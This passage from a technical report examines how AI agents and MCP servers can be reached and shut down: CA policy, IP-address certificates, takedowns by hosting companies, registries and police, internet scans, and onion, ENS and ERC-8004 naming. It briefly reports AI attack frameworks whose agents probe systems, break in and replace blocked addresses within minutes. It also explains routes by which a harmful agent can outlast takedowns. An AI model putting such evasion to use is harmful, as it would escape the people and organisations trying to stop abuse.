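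Both arrangements must be in place before the client connects. The personal assistant that has just found travel.example has neither the company's private CA nor its key, and accepting either from an unknown agent would be reckless. Installing a private CA is especially risky because, unless the client restricts it, its owner can sign certificates for any name, including that of the user's bank. Refusal by public CAs is therefore an obstacle for an agent that needs strangers to trust it, but not for an operator who wants to control software they wrote and spread themselves, since that software can come with the right key.

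### Whether CAs should judge what an agent does

Let's Encrypt does not think CAs should police content. Josh Aas, who heads the nonprofit that runs it, made the case in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* (2015). He argued that an ordinary certificate identifies a domain and doesn't vouch for the owner's honesty or the site's safety, even if many people think it does.

Aas also doubted that CAs would do the job well. They don't see what a site shows its visitors, while Google and Microsoft scan huge numbers of pages. A site's content can change many times during one certificate's life, and an otherwise honest site may have a single bad page. If one CA is strict, criminals can go to a more tolerant one, so the weakest CA determines how much protection the public gets. Finally, Aas expected almost every site to need a certificate eventually, so a wrongful refusal would take a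 lawful site offline and make CAs gatekeepers of speech.

At first, Let's Encrypt nevertheless checked each domain against Google Safe Browsing, a list of dangerous sites, and refused certificates to those flagged for phishing or malware. It did this because many people weren't ready for CAs to give up the task. It ended these checks on January 10, 2019.

The security company Netcraft took the other side in 2017. In the first three months of that year it blocked phishing on more than 47,500 sites with valid certificates. It blocked 19,700 of these sites entirely, and of those, 61% had certificates from Let's Encrypt and 36% from Comodo. Netcraft argued that CAs could foresee much of this misuse and combat it automatically, so they should reconsider their policy.

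The figures support both sides. Criminals relied on two CAs, so stricter rules at just those two would have inconvenienced nearly all of them, at least until they found others. But Let's Encrypt was already checking Safe Browsing and still issued certificates to about 12,000 of the sites (61% of 19,700). The check probably missed them because criminals usually get a certificate before they start phishing, so Google has nothing to flag when the certificate is issued.

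Shorter lifetimes weaken that objection, and also Aas's point that content changes faster than certificates. A CA can recheck a domain at each renewal, which comes about every 60 days for a 90-day certificate and about every 80 hours for a 160-hour one. With the shorter certificate, a phishing agent that Google flagged on Monday could be refused renewal by Thursday and unreachable for ordinary clients a few days later, unless it found another CA. The objection about switching CAs is as strong as it was in 2015, and the censorship objection is stronger, because A2A requires encrypted connections in production and an agent that no public CA will serve can't deal with ordinary A2A clients.

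An American CA must obey American sanctions whatever its views on policing content, so the ban on dealing with FUNNULL, the scam infrastructure company, applies to CAs as well as registrars. The ban is easier to apply than a judgment about content because the government has already named the customer. It works only if the CA can recognise that customer, but an ordinary certificate request proves control of a domain without revealing who controls it.

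Aas preferred that browsers warn people about dangerous sites, since a browser maker can respond within hours and flag a single page. But a personal assistant written in Python doesn't get Chrome's warnings, so it may connect to a flagged agent with no protection beyond the certificate check. The assistant's supplier could close this gap by checking each new agent against a list of dangerous sites before sending it a task. This would work no matter which CA had certified the agent, and a mistaken entry would cut the travel company off from one supplier's customers rather than from everyone.

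## Reaching agents without a domain name

Suppose the travel company has lost travel.example but still has its machine at 192.0.2.10 (an address reserved for documentation, used here in place of a real one). The company can give clients a URL that contains the IP address, such as `https://192.0.2.10/mcp` or `https://192.0.2.10/.well-known/agent-card.json`. Clients can connect to either without a DNS lookup, so the connection doesn't depend on the registrar, the registry or the resolver operators.

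### Whether A2A, MCP and their clients accept an address

A2A and the Model Context Protocol both allow endpoints without a domain name. A2A requires an absolute HTTPS URL in production, but the URL can use an IP address instead of a host name. The Model Context Protocol requires a server to provide one HTTP endpoint path. It gives `https://example.com/mcp` as an example but doesn't require a domain name.

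A2A's rules don't allow plain HTTP, which is unencrypted, in production, but only clients that enforce the rule will reject it. MCP's transport rules permit plain HTTP. In *It's 2 AM*, Cruz connected Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, to a database server at `http://localhost:8080/message`. The test shows that Gemini CLI accepts plain HTTP and needs no registered domain name when the server is on the user's own machine ("localhost"). It doesn't show whether Gemini CLI would treat a server run by someone else the same way, and other assistants may be stricter.

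An assistant that runs inside a web page can connect to fewer servers than one that runs outside a browser. Browsers normally stop a page loaded over HTTPS from calling a plain HTTP address on the internet. MCP servers must also check the `Origin` header, which identifies the website a browser request came from, and reject requests where it is invalid. This check protects against DNS rebinding, an attack in which an attacker points a malicious page's domain at a server on the visitor's machine. The check rarely affects an assistant written in Python, because such an assistant doesn't have to send the header.

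Over plain HTTP, anyone on the network path can read a customer's card number or change a booking, and the client can't tell whose machine has answered. A careful assistant should refuse to send a booking this way.

A bare address also fails on many shared machines. The server normally picks the right service using the host name the client sends, and a client with only an address has no name to send. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, a study by the internet-scanning company Censys, found 12,520 MCP services on April 28, 2026. Of these, 7,697 (61.5%) were reachable by address alone, and the other 4,823 needed a host name. Many of the first group probably have domain names too, so 61.5% is an upper limit on the share with no domain name.

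### Certificates for IP addresses

A client that connects to `https://192.0.2.10/mcp` looks for that IP address in the server's certificate. A certificate that lists only travel.example fails the check, even if the owner of travel.example runs the server. For years, only a few certificate authorities issued certificates for IP addresses. Let's Encrypt issued its first in 2025 and made them generally available in January 2026, for both IPv4 and IPv6.

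The company can prove control of the address in two ways:

- **By file.** The CA gives the company a random value. The company puts a file containing it at a fixed path on the machine, and the CA connects to 192.0.2.10 and downloads the file. ACME, the protocol for automated certificates, calls this method http-01.
- **By TLS handshake.** The CA connects to the address over TLS, and the server answers with a special temporary certificate that contains the proof. This method is tls-alpn-01.

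Let's Encrypt doesn't allow validation by DNS record for an IP address, so certifying one doesn't depend on DNS answers, whereas certifying a domain does. To get a false certificate for 192.0.2.10, an attacker has to divert traffic meant for that address, which is harder because Let's Encrypt checks from several distant places.

Let's Encrypt's certificates for IP addresses last only 160 hours, because addresses change hands more easily than domain names. A home internet provider may give a customer a new address without warning, and a hosting company lends an address only while the customer pays. The 160-hour limit is Let's Encrypt's own policy, and another certificate authority could issue IP address certificates that last up to the general limit of 200 days.

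Suppose the travel company gets its certificate at noon on Monday and gives up the machine on Tuesday. On Wednesday the hosting company assigns 192.0.2.10 to a florist. The travel company still has a valid certificate for the florist's address until 4 a.m. the following Monday. It can't do much with the certificate, since the traffic now goes to the florist, but a dishonest former customer with a 200-day certificate would have more than six months to find a way to divert that traffic.

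The travel company's clients have a worse problem, because the florist can get a new certificate for 192.0.2.10 within minutes. An assistant that saved the old endpoint will connect, find a valid certificate for the right address, and send the florist its API key and its user's travel plans. A hosting company can reassign an address as soon as it is free, whereas a stranger must wait about 35 days to register a deleted domain name. An assistant that also stored the travel company's public key and checks it would notice the change.

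Other networks may also be blocking the florist's address if the previous customer used it to run a harmful agent, and nobody is likely to tell the network operators that the address has a new user.

### Who can cut off an address

Five regional registries, including RIPE NCC in Europe and ARIN in North America, record who holds each block of IP addresses. The holder, usually a network operator, uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to neighbouring networks that it can deliver traffic for those addresses, and they pass the announcement on. A hosting company may announce its own blocks or rely on another network to do so. The travel company rents its address from the hosting company.

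| Who acts | What it can do | Time to take effect | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting company | Shut down the machine or take back the address | Minutes | Other customers on the same machine, if any |
| Network that announces the address | Drop traffic to that one address | Minutes | Everyone who shares the address |
| The same network, or one that connects it to the internet | Withdraw or refuse the whole block | Minutes | Usually at least 256 addresses |
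| Regional registry | Change or cancel the record of who holds the block | Slow, with little direct effect on traffic | Potentially every customer in the block |

These times start when the organisation decides to act, and the investigation before that can take days, as it does at a registrar. A suspended domain can stay reachable for two days while resolvers' cached answers expire, but blocking an IP address involves no such delay. When the hosting company disconnects 192.0.2.10, open connections break too. The hosting company is also the only organisation in the table that can stop the agent's program.

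The figure of 256 in the third row comes from BGP practice. Networks generally ignore IPv4 announcements for blocks of fewer than 256 addresses, so withdrawing an announcement is a crude way to act against one agent. Withdrawal makes more sense when a hosting company protects its criminal customers. In November 2008, McColo's internet providers disconnected the Californian hosting company because it hosted spam operations. Spam worldwide fell by at least half almost at once, but recovered over the following months as the senders moved elsewhere.

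A regional registry has little to do with daily traffic. In November 2011, Dutch police ordered RIPE NCC to lock its records for four address blocks connected with a malware case. The lock prevented changes to the records, but networks could still carry traffic to those addresses. RIPE NCC removed the lock in January 2012 and challenged the order in court. The registry's public records are more useful for finding which network to contact than for blocking traffic.

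Police often seize the servers themselves. In November 2026, Europol and its partners seized 235 servers and 257 domains in operations against three kinds of malware, according to a summary in Shadowserver's *Media Coverage*. A month earlier, the Brooklyn district attorney disrupted a cryptocurrency scam by seizing 241 domains and 112 servers, and thanked UltaHost, a hosting company, for its help. Seizing both prevents the operator from pointing a new domain at the old server.

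A small number of companies host many of the MCP servers that strangers can reach. Amazon's two networks hosted 2,801 (22.4%) of the services that Censys found, and the eight largest networks, owned by seven companies, hosted 5,183 (41%). Those companies could act quickly against a large share of harmful servers, but an operator can rent a machine elsewhere. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) cites an analysis of AI hacking software whose agents replaced blocked addresses within minutes.

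### Blocking an address that many services share

An internet provider can also block its users' traffic to an address, with or without a court order. The block affects only users on that provider's network, but it cuts them off from every service at the address. In August 2022, Austrian providers obeyed a copyright order against 14 websites by blocking 11 Cloudflare addresses. Thousands of unrelated sites that used the same addresses became unreachable in Austria.

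MCP servers share addresses too. Censys found two or more servers on 1,871 of its 8,758 addresses (21.4%), including one address with 177. Blocking that address to stop one harmful server could cut off the other 176. The company that runs the shared machine can usually remove just the harmful server, as a hosting platform can with an agent on its domain.

### What scans of the internet have found

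There are about 4.3 billion possible IPv4 addresses, few enough for a scanner to try them all. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) describes a simple scan of this kind for Ollama, a program that runs AI models on a user's own machine. Ollama normally accepts requests on port 11434, a number that distinguishes it from other services on the same machine. The researchers tried that port across the whole IPv4 address space on all but three days of a year. When a machine gave a valid Ollama reply, they requested its list of models.

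MCP servers are harder to find because they have no standard port (Padilla, 2026, *Exposed by Design*). The usual approach is to collect likely addresses and then send each one the opening message of an MCP session. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 28,715 address and port combinations from Shodan and FOFA, two search engines for machines on the internet. Of these, 7,973 replied as MCP servers should. Two researchers checked 100 of them by hand and found one mistake.

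Three security companies had made earlier counts: Knostic, where Goldberg reported the results; Bitsight, where Cruz works; and Trend Micro, in its *Update on Exposed MCP Servers*.

| Count | Date | Method | MCP servers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | 2025 | Shodan and custom tools | 1,862 |
| Trend Micro | July 2025, then some months later | Scans for servers without basic security | 492, then 1,467 |
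| Cruz | Late 2025 | Likely addresses, with three common paths tried on each | About 1,000 without authorization |
| Censys | April 28, 2026 | The company's own internet scan | 12,520, and over 21,000 by May 6 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | Two search engines, then a test message | 7,973 |
| Padilla | July 2026 | Eleven sources, then a test message | 640 |

The table doesn't give a reliable growth rate because the methods differ so much. By April 28, Censys had been looking for MCP servers for only four days, so part of the jump to 21,000 came from its scanner finding servers that already existed. Padilla's much lower number counts only servers that passed the study's own confirmation test.

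Zhou and colleagues found that 3,233 of the 7,973 servers they studied (40.55%) offered their tools without requiring a login. One gave access to more than 5,000 customer records that its owner had meant to keep internal.

All these scans miss many servers. They can't find local MCP servers, which accept no connections from the network. Cruz tried only three paths on each machine and would have missed a server at any other path. A scan by address can also miss a server that needs a host name, and IPv6 has far too many addresses to try one by one.

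Scan results also go out of date quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one run, 41.6% had disappeared by the next, about three days later, though some may only have been down temporarily. Some of what scanners find isn't real. Censys concluded that one server whose configuration data seemed to contain numerous API keys was probably a decoy or a test.

Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, searched for A2A agents by domain name. They requested an agent card over HTTPS from 36.1 million registered domains and got 310 valid ones. Their search would have missed an agent at a bare IP address or on a platform customer's subdomain. With so few found, most A2A agents probably run privately or at addresses that such a search doesn't reach.

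### Scans for AI attack tools

Scanners can find some agents that attack others, because operators leave their control panels open to the internet. One example is ARTEX, a framework in which AI agents search for weaknesses in computer systems and try to break in. Its developer removed the code from GitHub on October 8, 2026, but an English translation appeared there the same day, and other people copied it thousands of times. Researchers cited by The Hacker News recognised ARTEX panels by their browser icon, which is the same in every copy. They counted 8,427 panels between June 1 and November 24, of which 7,596 first appeared after the developer removed the code.

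The median panel was reachable for eight days. Panels are counted by address, so one that moved to a new machine counts twice. Many panels belong to researchers and companies that test their own security.

*Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) describes a daily scan for 15 such frameworks by Shadowserver, a nonprofit security organisation. The scan found about 4,200 exposed copies on November 23. Shadowserver also runs decoy machines that record attacks. In the two weeks to November 23, just over 80 addresses running these frameworks generated more than 10,000 events on the decoys. The decoys cover only a small part of the internet, so the other 4,100 or so may have attacked machines elsewhere, but an exposed panel alone doesn't prove an attack.

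Shadowserver sends the addresses for free to the networks responsible for them, so a hosting company can find out which of its machines run these tools and question the customers. None of this involves a domain name. An operator can avoid the scan by letting only its own computers open the panel, and the agents' outgoing attacks still continue.

### Discovery on a local network

A client that doesn't know an agent's address can sometimes ask the machines around it. Multicast DNS sends a question to every device on the same local network, and the devices answer for themselves. Printers have long used it to announce themselves to nearby computers. Jakab and Brockners (2026), in *Zero-Configuration Agent Discovery*, propose it for agents. Suppose the travel company puts an agent on a computer in its shop. The records might be:

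```
_agent._tcp.local.          PTR  booking._agent._tcp.local.
booking._agent._tcp.local.  SRV  0 0 8002 desk1.local.
booking._agent._tcp.local.  TXT  "proto=a2a" "agentId=booking"
    "cardUrl=https://desk1.local:8002/.well-known/agent-card.json"
```

1. A customer's phone joins the shop's Wi-Fi, and the assistant on it asks every device for agents under `_agent._tcp.local`.
2. The shop's computer answers with the first record, which gives the agent's name.
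3. The assistant gets the other two records. They supply the machine, the port, the protocol and the location of the agent card.
4. It downloads the card and starts an ordinary A2A exchange.

Names that end in .local don't come from a registry, so no registrar can suspend them. Whoever runs the Wi-Fi can still block the multicast messages used to find these names, or disconnect the agent's computer. Those messages don't leave the local network, so a harmful agent can attract only people on that network.

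Any device on a public network can impersonate an agent by announcing itself as "booking". *DNS-Based Service Discovery for Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Agents* (Zhao, 2026) therefore forbids a client to save an agent as trusted based only on its announcement. The client must first get the agent's card and verify any signature on it.

Zhao's version also lets an A2A client build the card's URL from the machine's IP address and port, because some programs can't look up .local names. The client uses plain HTTP unless the announcement specifies HTTPS. One product already worked this way in August 2026, although both proposals are individual drafts that the IETF has not approved.

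HTTPS is hard to use here because the CA/Browser Forum doesn't let public CAs issue certificates for .local names or private addresses such as 192.168.1.5. The shop needs clients that already trust its private CA or have its key, and a passing customer's assistant does neither.

### Names made from a public key

Tor, a free network that hides its users' locations, lets an operator create a name without registering it anywhere. The service at such a name is an onion service. Its software generates a pair of keys and calculates the name from the public one:

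name = base32(public key + checksum + version) + ".onion"

The key is 32 bytes long, the checksum is two bytes and the version is one byte, which makes 35 bytes, or 280 bits. Base32 encodes five bits per character, so the name has 56 characters before the ending.

1. The service chooses several Tor relays, which are machines that volunteers run, as its introduction points. It signs a list of them and stores it with other relays.
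2. The client, which needs Tor software, calculates from the name which relays hold the list, downloads it and checks the signature.
3. The client picks another relay as a meeting point and tells the service about it through an introduction point.
4. Both sides connect to the meeting point through chains of relays, so neither learns the other's IP address.

A client can check the service's key against its onion name, so the connection needs no CA. No registrar or registry can remove the name, and nobody can take it over without the private key. However, an assistant that uses ordinary DNS can't reach it unless the developer adds Tor, so an onion name is a poor way to offer hotel bookings to strangers. It suits an operator who controls the software at both ends, or whose customers are willing to install Tor.

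An agent reached through an onion service still runs on a machine that somebody can find. Hansa, a large drug market, operated as an onion service. A security company noticed a test version of the site exposed on the ordinary internet at a Dutch hosting company, and the tip helped Dutch police trace the real servers. The police secretly took over the market on June 20, 2017, and ran it for a month while buyers and sellers kept logging in at the same onion address. They gave Europol about 10,000 buyers' addresses that were outside the Netherlands.

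An onion service's key is normally on its server, so whoever seizes the server can also take over the name. Tor couldn't warn users of the darknet market Hansa because the police had its servers and could answer at the same name. After an ordinary domain seizure, a client that stored the operator's key can detect the change.

### What the operator gives up

The biggest thing the travel company loses without a domain name is an identifier that stays the same when its machine changes. The company can move travel.example to another hosting company by editing one DNS record, and new connections go to the new machine once the cached record expires. If clients use only an IP address, every move disrupts them much as losing a domain would, and the company can't leave a forwarding notice at the old address because the hosting company's next customer has it.

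A company can keep its IP addresses when it changes hosting companies if it holds its own address block. In practice, the block must contain at least 256 IPv4 addresses, and the company depends on a regional registry and on a network willing to announce the block. An operator can move an onion service to another machine without changing its address by copying the private key, but only Tor users can reach the service.

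A person who sees a bare address such as 192.0.2.10 also can't tell whether it belongs to a travel company, and a certificate for the address proves only who controls it at the moment. Phishers seem to avoid bare addresses, which made up only 1.4% of the phishing indicators in PhishEye's count. That figure may be a poor guide to attacks on agents, since the look of an address makes no difference to an assistant. A developer could make an assistant refuse bare addresses from strangers, which would inconvenience few honest services.

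Finally, the company has to tell its clients each new address. It could use an agent registry or a messaging channel, as the DDoS-for-hire services did on Telegram, but the organisation that runs the registry or messaging service can remove the message. It could also write the address into a blockchain record, which no single company can delete. Clients that have stored the company's signing key can check a new card received by any of these routes.

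## ENS and other blockchain records

The travel company could announce its new address on a blockchain, a ledger copied onto thousands of independently run computers called nodes. The owner of one node can't delete an entry from the others. Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, also stores programs called contracts. All the nodes run the same contract code, so a contract's data changes only in ways its code allows.

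The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) consists of such contracts. The company can register travel.eth there, attach an address to it and change that address at any time, without asking a registrar or a DNS registry.

### From travel.eth to a record

ENS identifies each name by a 32-byte number, the namehash. Johnson (2016), in *ERC-137*, proposed the system so that people could use memorable names for resources that may change. The calculation is recursive, as ENS's *Name Processing* explains, and starts from an empty name:

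```
namehash("")           = 32 zero bytes
namehash(label.parent) = keccak256( namehash(parent) + keccak256(label) )
```

A label is the part of a name between two dots, and the plus sign joins two values end to end. Keccak256 is a hash function with a 32-byte output. For travel.eth, with the long numbers shortened, the calculation is:

```
namehash("eth")        = keccak256( 000000... + keccak256("eth") )
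                       = keccak256( 000000... + 4f5b81... )
                       = 93cdeb...
namehash("travel.eth") = keccak256( 93cdeb... + keccak256("travel") )
```

The result for booking.travel.eth would use the result for travel.eth in the same way, so ENS can keep a hierarchy of names, as the DNS does, without storing their text.

A client that wants to reach the agent goes through three steps, which ENS's *Implementer’s Guide* sets out:

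1. It puts the name into a standard form, for instance by changing capitals to small letters, and calculates the namehash.
2. It asks the ENS registry contract which resolver contract handles that number. (These are programs on Ethereum, unlike the companies and servers that the DNS calls registries and resolvers.)
3. It asks the resolver contract for the record it wants.

The record can be an Ethereum account for payments, a piece of text or a content hash. Developers have proposed standard text records for agents, which might look like this for the travel company:

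```
travel.eth
  services[a2a] = "https://travel.example/.well-known/agent-card.json"
  services[mcp] = "https://192.0.2.10/mcp"
```

A content hash identifies a file by a fingerprint of its contents. A client uses the hash to fetch the file from a network such as IPFS, where many computers can offer the same file. This could work for an agent card, which is only a file, as long as at least one computer still offers a copy. It doesn't work for the agent itself, which needs a machine to run its program and answer requests.

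In version 2 of ENS, client software makes a single call to a contract called the Universal Resolver. According to ENS's *Resolution*, that contract finds the right resolver contract and returns the record, and it uses a mirror of the old system for names whose owners haven't moved them to version 2 yet.

### Who can change or end the name

Whoever has the private key of the Ethereum account that holds travel.eth owns the name and can change its records or transfer it to another account. A thief who copies the key can do the same, and no registrar can reverse the theft.

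A .eth name also expires if nobody pays to renew it. Under the original contracts, a six-letter name like "travel" costs $5 a year, and the owner has 90 days after expiry to renew before anyone else can register it. The owner can pay for decades in advance, and anyone else can pay too, so a name can stay registered even after its owner is arrested.

Names beneath travel.eth depend on it. In version 2, a lookup passes through each parent name in turn, and ENS's *Universal Resolver v2* notes that when a parent expires, all the names beneath it stop resolving. An agent at travel-42.cloudhost.eth would depend on its hosting company much as an agent at travel-42.cloudhost.example does.

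ENS Labs develops the ENS software, and the ENS DAO, whose members hold a voting token, controls certain settings in the contracts. Under the original contracts, the DAO can change prices and replace the contract that sells names, but it can't take an unexpired .eth name from its owner. The Universal Resolver may be a new point of control, because anyone who can replace that contract could change the answers that most software receives.

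| Party | Power over travel.eth | What a court could order |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Change its records, transfer it or let it expire | Any of these, with fines or prison for refusing |
| ENS DAO | Change prices and the sale of names | A vote to use those powers |
| ENS Labs | Run its own website and publish software | Hiding the name on that website |
| Company that runs an Ethereum node | Answer its own customers' requests | Refusing requests for the name's records |
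| Gateway operator | Show .eth names to ordinary browsers | Refusing to show this one |
| Hosting company | Run the machine that the record leads to | Shutting it down |

Of the orders in the table, only the one to the owner can change the record itself. It works if the court can find and punish the owner, or if the police seize the key. With the key, the police could point travel.eth at their own server, as they can after seizing an ordinary domain. But they can't have a cooperative American company make the change for them, which is how they usually seize a .com name.

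Suing the DAO is possible in principle. In 2023, a federal court in California entered a default judgment against Ooki DAO, which ran a trading service, after treating it as an association that the government could sue. But a judgment can't give a DAO powers that its contracts lack, and many of its voters may be anonymous or abroad.

### What travel.eth still depends on

If an assistant looks up travel.eth in the DNS, its resolver reports that the name doesn't exist, because the DNS root has no entry for .eth. ICANN is unlikely ever to add .eth, because it reserves three-letter country codes and ETH is Ethiopia's. Public certificate authorities can't issue a certificate for travel.eth either, since they check control of a name through the DNS.

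The assistant's developer therefore has to add support for ENS, which isn't among A2A's standard ways of finding an agent. After reading a record, the assistant connects to the address it contains. In the example above, suspending travel.example would still break the A2A entry. The MCP entry would keep working because it uses an IP address, though the hosting company can disconnect that address.

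People who don't have ENS software often use a gateway, a website such as eth.limo that does the lookup for them. To reach travel.eth, a browser requests travel.eth.limo, which is an ordinary domain name with an ordinary certificate. The gateway reads the ENS record and returns the content. Its operator can refuse to serve a particular name. If a registrar or registry suspends eth.limo, every .eth name becomes unreachable through it.

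Reading ENS records from Ethereum requires a node. A developer can run one, but it takes a lot of storage and time to set up, so most use a company such as Infura or Alchemy, whose nodes are at ordinary web addresses. The sample code in ENS's documentation has a blank for such an address. These companies can refuse requests. In August 2022, the United States sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides the source of cryptocurrency payments, and Infura and Alchemy then blocked requests to its contracts. The contracts kept running, and people could still use them through other nodes.

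Storing data on Ethereum costs money, so some names keep their records on cheaper networks or private servers. ENS gives jesse.base.eth as an example. When a client requests such a record, the resolver contract returns an error containing a gateway's web address. The client requests the data from that address and passes the reply back to the contract, which can check it. A well-designed contract will reject a forged reply, but it can't ensure that the gateway responds. If the gateway is at records.example and the registry suspends that domain, the name still exists on Ethereum, but clients can't retrieve its records.

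### The eth.link case

In 2022, the eth.link gateway failed because of a dispute over its domain registration. The gateway let people open an ENS name in any browser by adding ".link" to it, and large projects such as the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap used it. The domain was registered through GoDaddy to Virgil Griffith, a former Ethereum Foundation scientist who let ENS Labs operate it. According to The Fashion Law's *GoDaddy Named in Ethereum Name Service Lawsuit Over eth.link Domain*, Griffith was by then serving 63 months in prison for helping North Koreans evade sanctions. Only he could renew the domain, so his imprisonment made renewal difficult.

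In August, GoDaddy announced that the domain had expired on July 26. ENS's developers had expected to have until September 5. But on September 3, Manifold Finance bought the name in an auction at another registrar, Dynadot, as CoinDesk's *Restored After Ethereum Name Service Wins Injunction Against GoDaddy* (2022) reports from the complaint. ForkLog gives the price as $851,919.

Griffith and the company behind ENS sued GoDaddy, Dynadot and Manifold in federal court in Arizona. They argued that GoDaddy had wrongly treated the name as expired and then sold it. Domain Name Wire, a trade publication, called the lawsuit "blustery" and thought that nobody had acted unfairly, although the normal process for expiring domains can look unfair.

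The judge sided with ENS for the time being and, according to ENS, ordered Dynadot to return the name immediately. The gateway was back online by September 19, 16 days after the auction.

The dispute did not change any .eth names or records on Ethereum, and software that read them directly was unaffected. But every link through eth.link depended on one domain registration, and the buyer intended to run the gateway itself, which would have let it decide what visitors to those links saw. ENS needed an ordinary court and registrar to get its gateway back, and such a court could also order a gateway seized.

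Nobody could have auctioned travel.eth in this way before it expired, and anyone could have renewed it while its owner was in prison. These are advantages over a domain, but they apply only to the ENS name itself, not to the domain names that people use to reach it.

### Handshake and Namecoin

Namecoin, another blockchain naming system, began in 2011 and has its own blockchain for names ending in .bit. OpenNIC, a volunteer-run DNS service, used to resolve .bit names but dropped them in 2019 because criminals were using them for malware. The names stayed on the blockchain, but OpenNIC's users then needed other software to reach any of them, including legitimate ones.

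Handshake replaces the DNS root with a blockchain on which people buy top-level domains, so ICANN can't remove those domains. Each domain's entry lists ordinary name servers and a fingerprint of the key that signs their answers. But a client needs a resolver that reads Handshake, and the last step of the lookup still goes to a DNS operator, who can stop answering. ENS can store the final record on the blockchain itself.

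### ERC-8004

An ENS name helps a client find an agent only if the client already has the name. ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for agent registries, also lets clients search for agents they don't already know about. Developers deployed the first registry contracts on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, but *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) still listed the standard as a draft in June.

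An entry has three parts, as Ethereum's *ERC-8004* describes:

1. **The identity token.** When the travel company registers its agent, the contract creates a token with a number, say 22, and assigns it to the company's Ethereum account. The agent's full identifier consists of the blockchain, the registry contract's address and this number.
2. **The link.** The token contains an address for a registration file. The file can be on an ordinary website or on IPFS, or the company can write its entire contents into the token.
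3. **The registration file.** This gives the agent's name, a description and a list of services, each with an endpoint.

A shortened file might be:

```json
{ "name": "Travel agent",
  "services": [
    { "name": "A2A",
      "endpoint": "https://travel.example/.well-known/agent-card.json" },
    { "name": "MCP", "endpoint": "https://travel.example/mcp" },
    { "name": "ENS", "endpoint": "travel.eth" }
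  ] }
```

A client reads the token, downloads the file, picks a service and connects to it in the usual way. An early version of the standard includes the sample endpoint `https://mcp.agent.eth/`, which an ordinary client couldn't use because it has a .eth name.

If the registry suspends travel.example, both web endpoints in this file stop working for new connections. But the company still has the token, so it can change the token's link or publish a new file that lists newtravel.example. Clients that kept the number 22 will find the new address. In the MCP Registry, by contrast, a company that loses its domain can no longer correct its own entry.

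A fraudulent agent gets the same benefit. Under the standard's rules, no catalogue operator can delete its entry, and its identifier stays the same no matter how many of its domains are suspended. The owner can also sell the token, along with any reputation built up under it.

The registry may be less permanent than the blockchain it runs on. SharedContext's *ERC-8004*, a set of notes for developers, describes the registry contracts as upgradeable. If so, whoever can upgrade them could in principle change how the contracts handle existing entries, and a court could direct an order to that person or group.

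### Links back to names

A fraudster can list the travel company's endpoints or ENS name in a registration file without permission, so clients need a way to check the connection. For an ordinary domain, the client can look for a file at `/.well-known/agent-registration.json` that lists the token. Pinata, a company that stores files on IPFS, says this isn't necessary if the registration file and the endpoint share a domain, because the operator has already shown control of the domain. Once the domain is suspended, the check fails even for an honest company.

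For an ENS name, *ENSIP-25* (premm.eth, raffy.eth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a text record instead. The owner of travel.eth adds a record whose label contains the registry's address and the number 22. A client that starts from the token looks up that record and accepts the link if the record isn't empty. This check doesn't use a domain. The record can remain after the owner sells the name, so *ENSIP-25* advises clients to watch for changes of owner.

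Some developers prefer to have blockchain entries point to a domain. An agent registered on three blockchains otherwise needs three transactions, with three fees, to change one endpoint. Agent Community, which maintains the AID proposal for publishing agents in DNS records, suggests listing a domain in all three entries and keeping the current endpoint in the DNS, so that one DNS edit changes the endpoint for all three. This is a sensible saving for an honest company, but it lets a registrar break all three entries by suspending the domain.

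### How many entries lead to a working agent

The number of registrations in ERC-8004 registries has grown quickly, though it may not reflect actual use. An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) gives the highest count, 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains up to September 1, 2026. BNB Chain had 324,450 of them, Base had 80,641 and Ethereum's main network had 50,657.

Few of the earliest entries lead to a usable registration file. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 entries on Ethereum, all created in under eight hours on the day the registry opened. By early April, only 2,144 had a link to a registration file. Of these links, 1,990 (93%) were ordinary HTTPS addresses and nine used IPFS. Liu tried to download all the files and got 72 that software could read. Most of the other links led to web pages instead of data,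 returned nothing or didn't respond.

This was the earliest group, and it may be unusually bad. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied every entry on three blockchains up to May 13:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |

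The last row works out to about 12,000 agents, or 7% of the total. The study's abstract describes them as having a "live" service, but the figures count services listed in the files, whether or not they work, so the number of working agents is probably lower.

The effect of a domain suspension also depends on where the files are stored. On BNB Smart Chain, 81% of entries had the whole file written into the token, so suspending a domain would not remove it. But hardly any of those files listed a service, so a client that read one usually found nothing to connect to. On Base, 27% of entries linked to an HTTPS address and 5% to IPFS.

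*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 entries on 26 blockchains on August 3, of which 20,922 (5.4%) listed an MCP service. Its figure for Base, 40,591, is lower than Xiong and colleagues' figure for May. The two studies evidently counted differently, so the difference between their totals doesn't measure growth.

Cheap registration explains much of the inflation. *Web3 x AI Agents* found that 264,877 accounts on BNB Chain registered about 1.2 agents each, which is consistent with people hoping to receive free tokens for taking part. On Avalanche, 54 accounts registered an average of 33.5 agents each. Limiting each account to a few agents would prevent the bulk registration seen on Avalanche but would not address the pattern on BNB Chain.

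### Ratings as a substitute for removal

If nobody can delete a harmful agent's entry, clients could at least warn one another. ERC-8004 has a second registry for this, where anyone can rate an agent except those who control it. The idea is sound, but the ratings so far are poor evidence. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as probable members of coordinated groups of fake accounts. The median cost of a rating on Base was about a quarter of a cent.

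A single rating can also control an agent's average, because the contract allows enormous scores. Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m. One more rating v moves the average to any target t if:

v = (n + 1) × t − n × m

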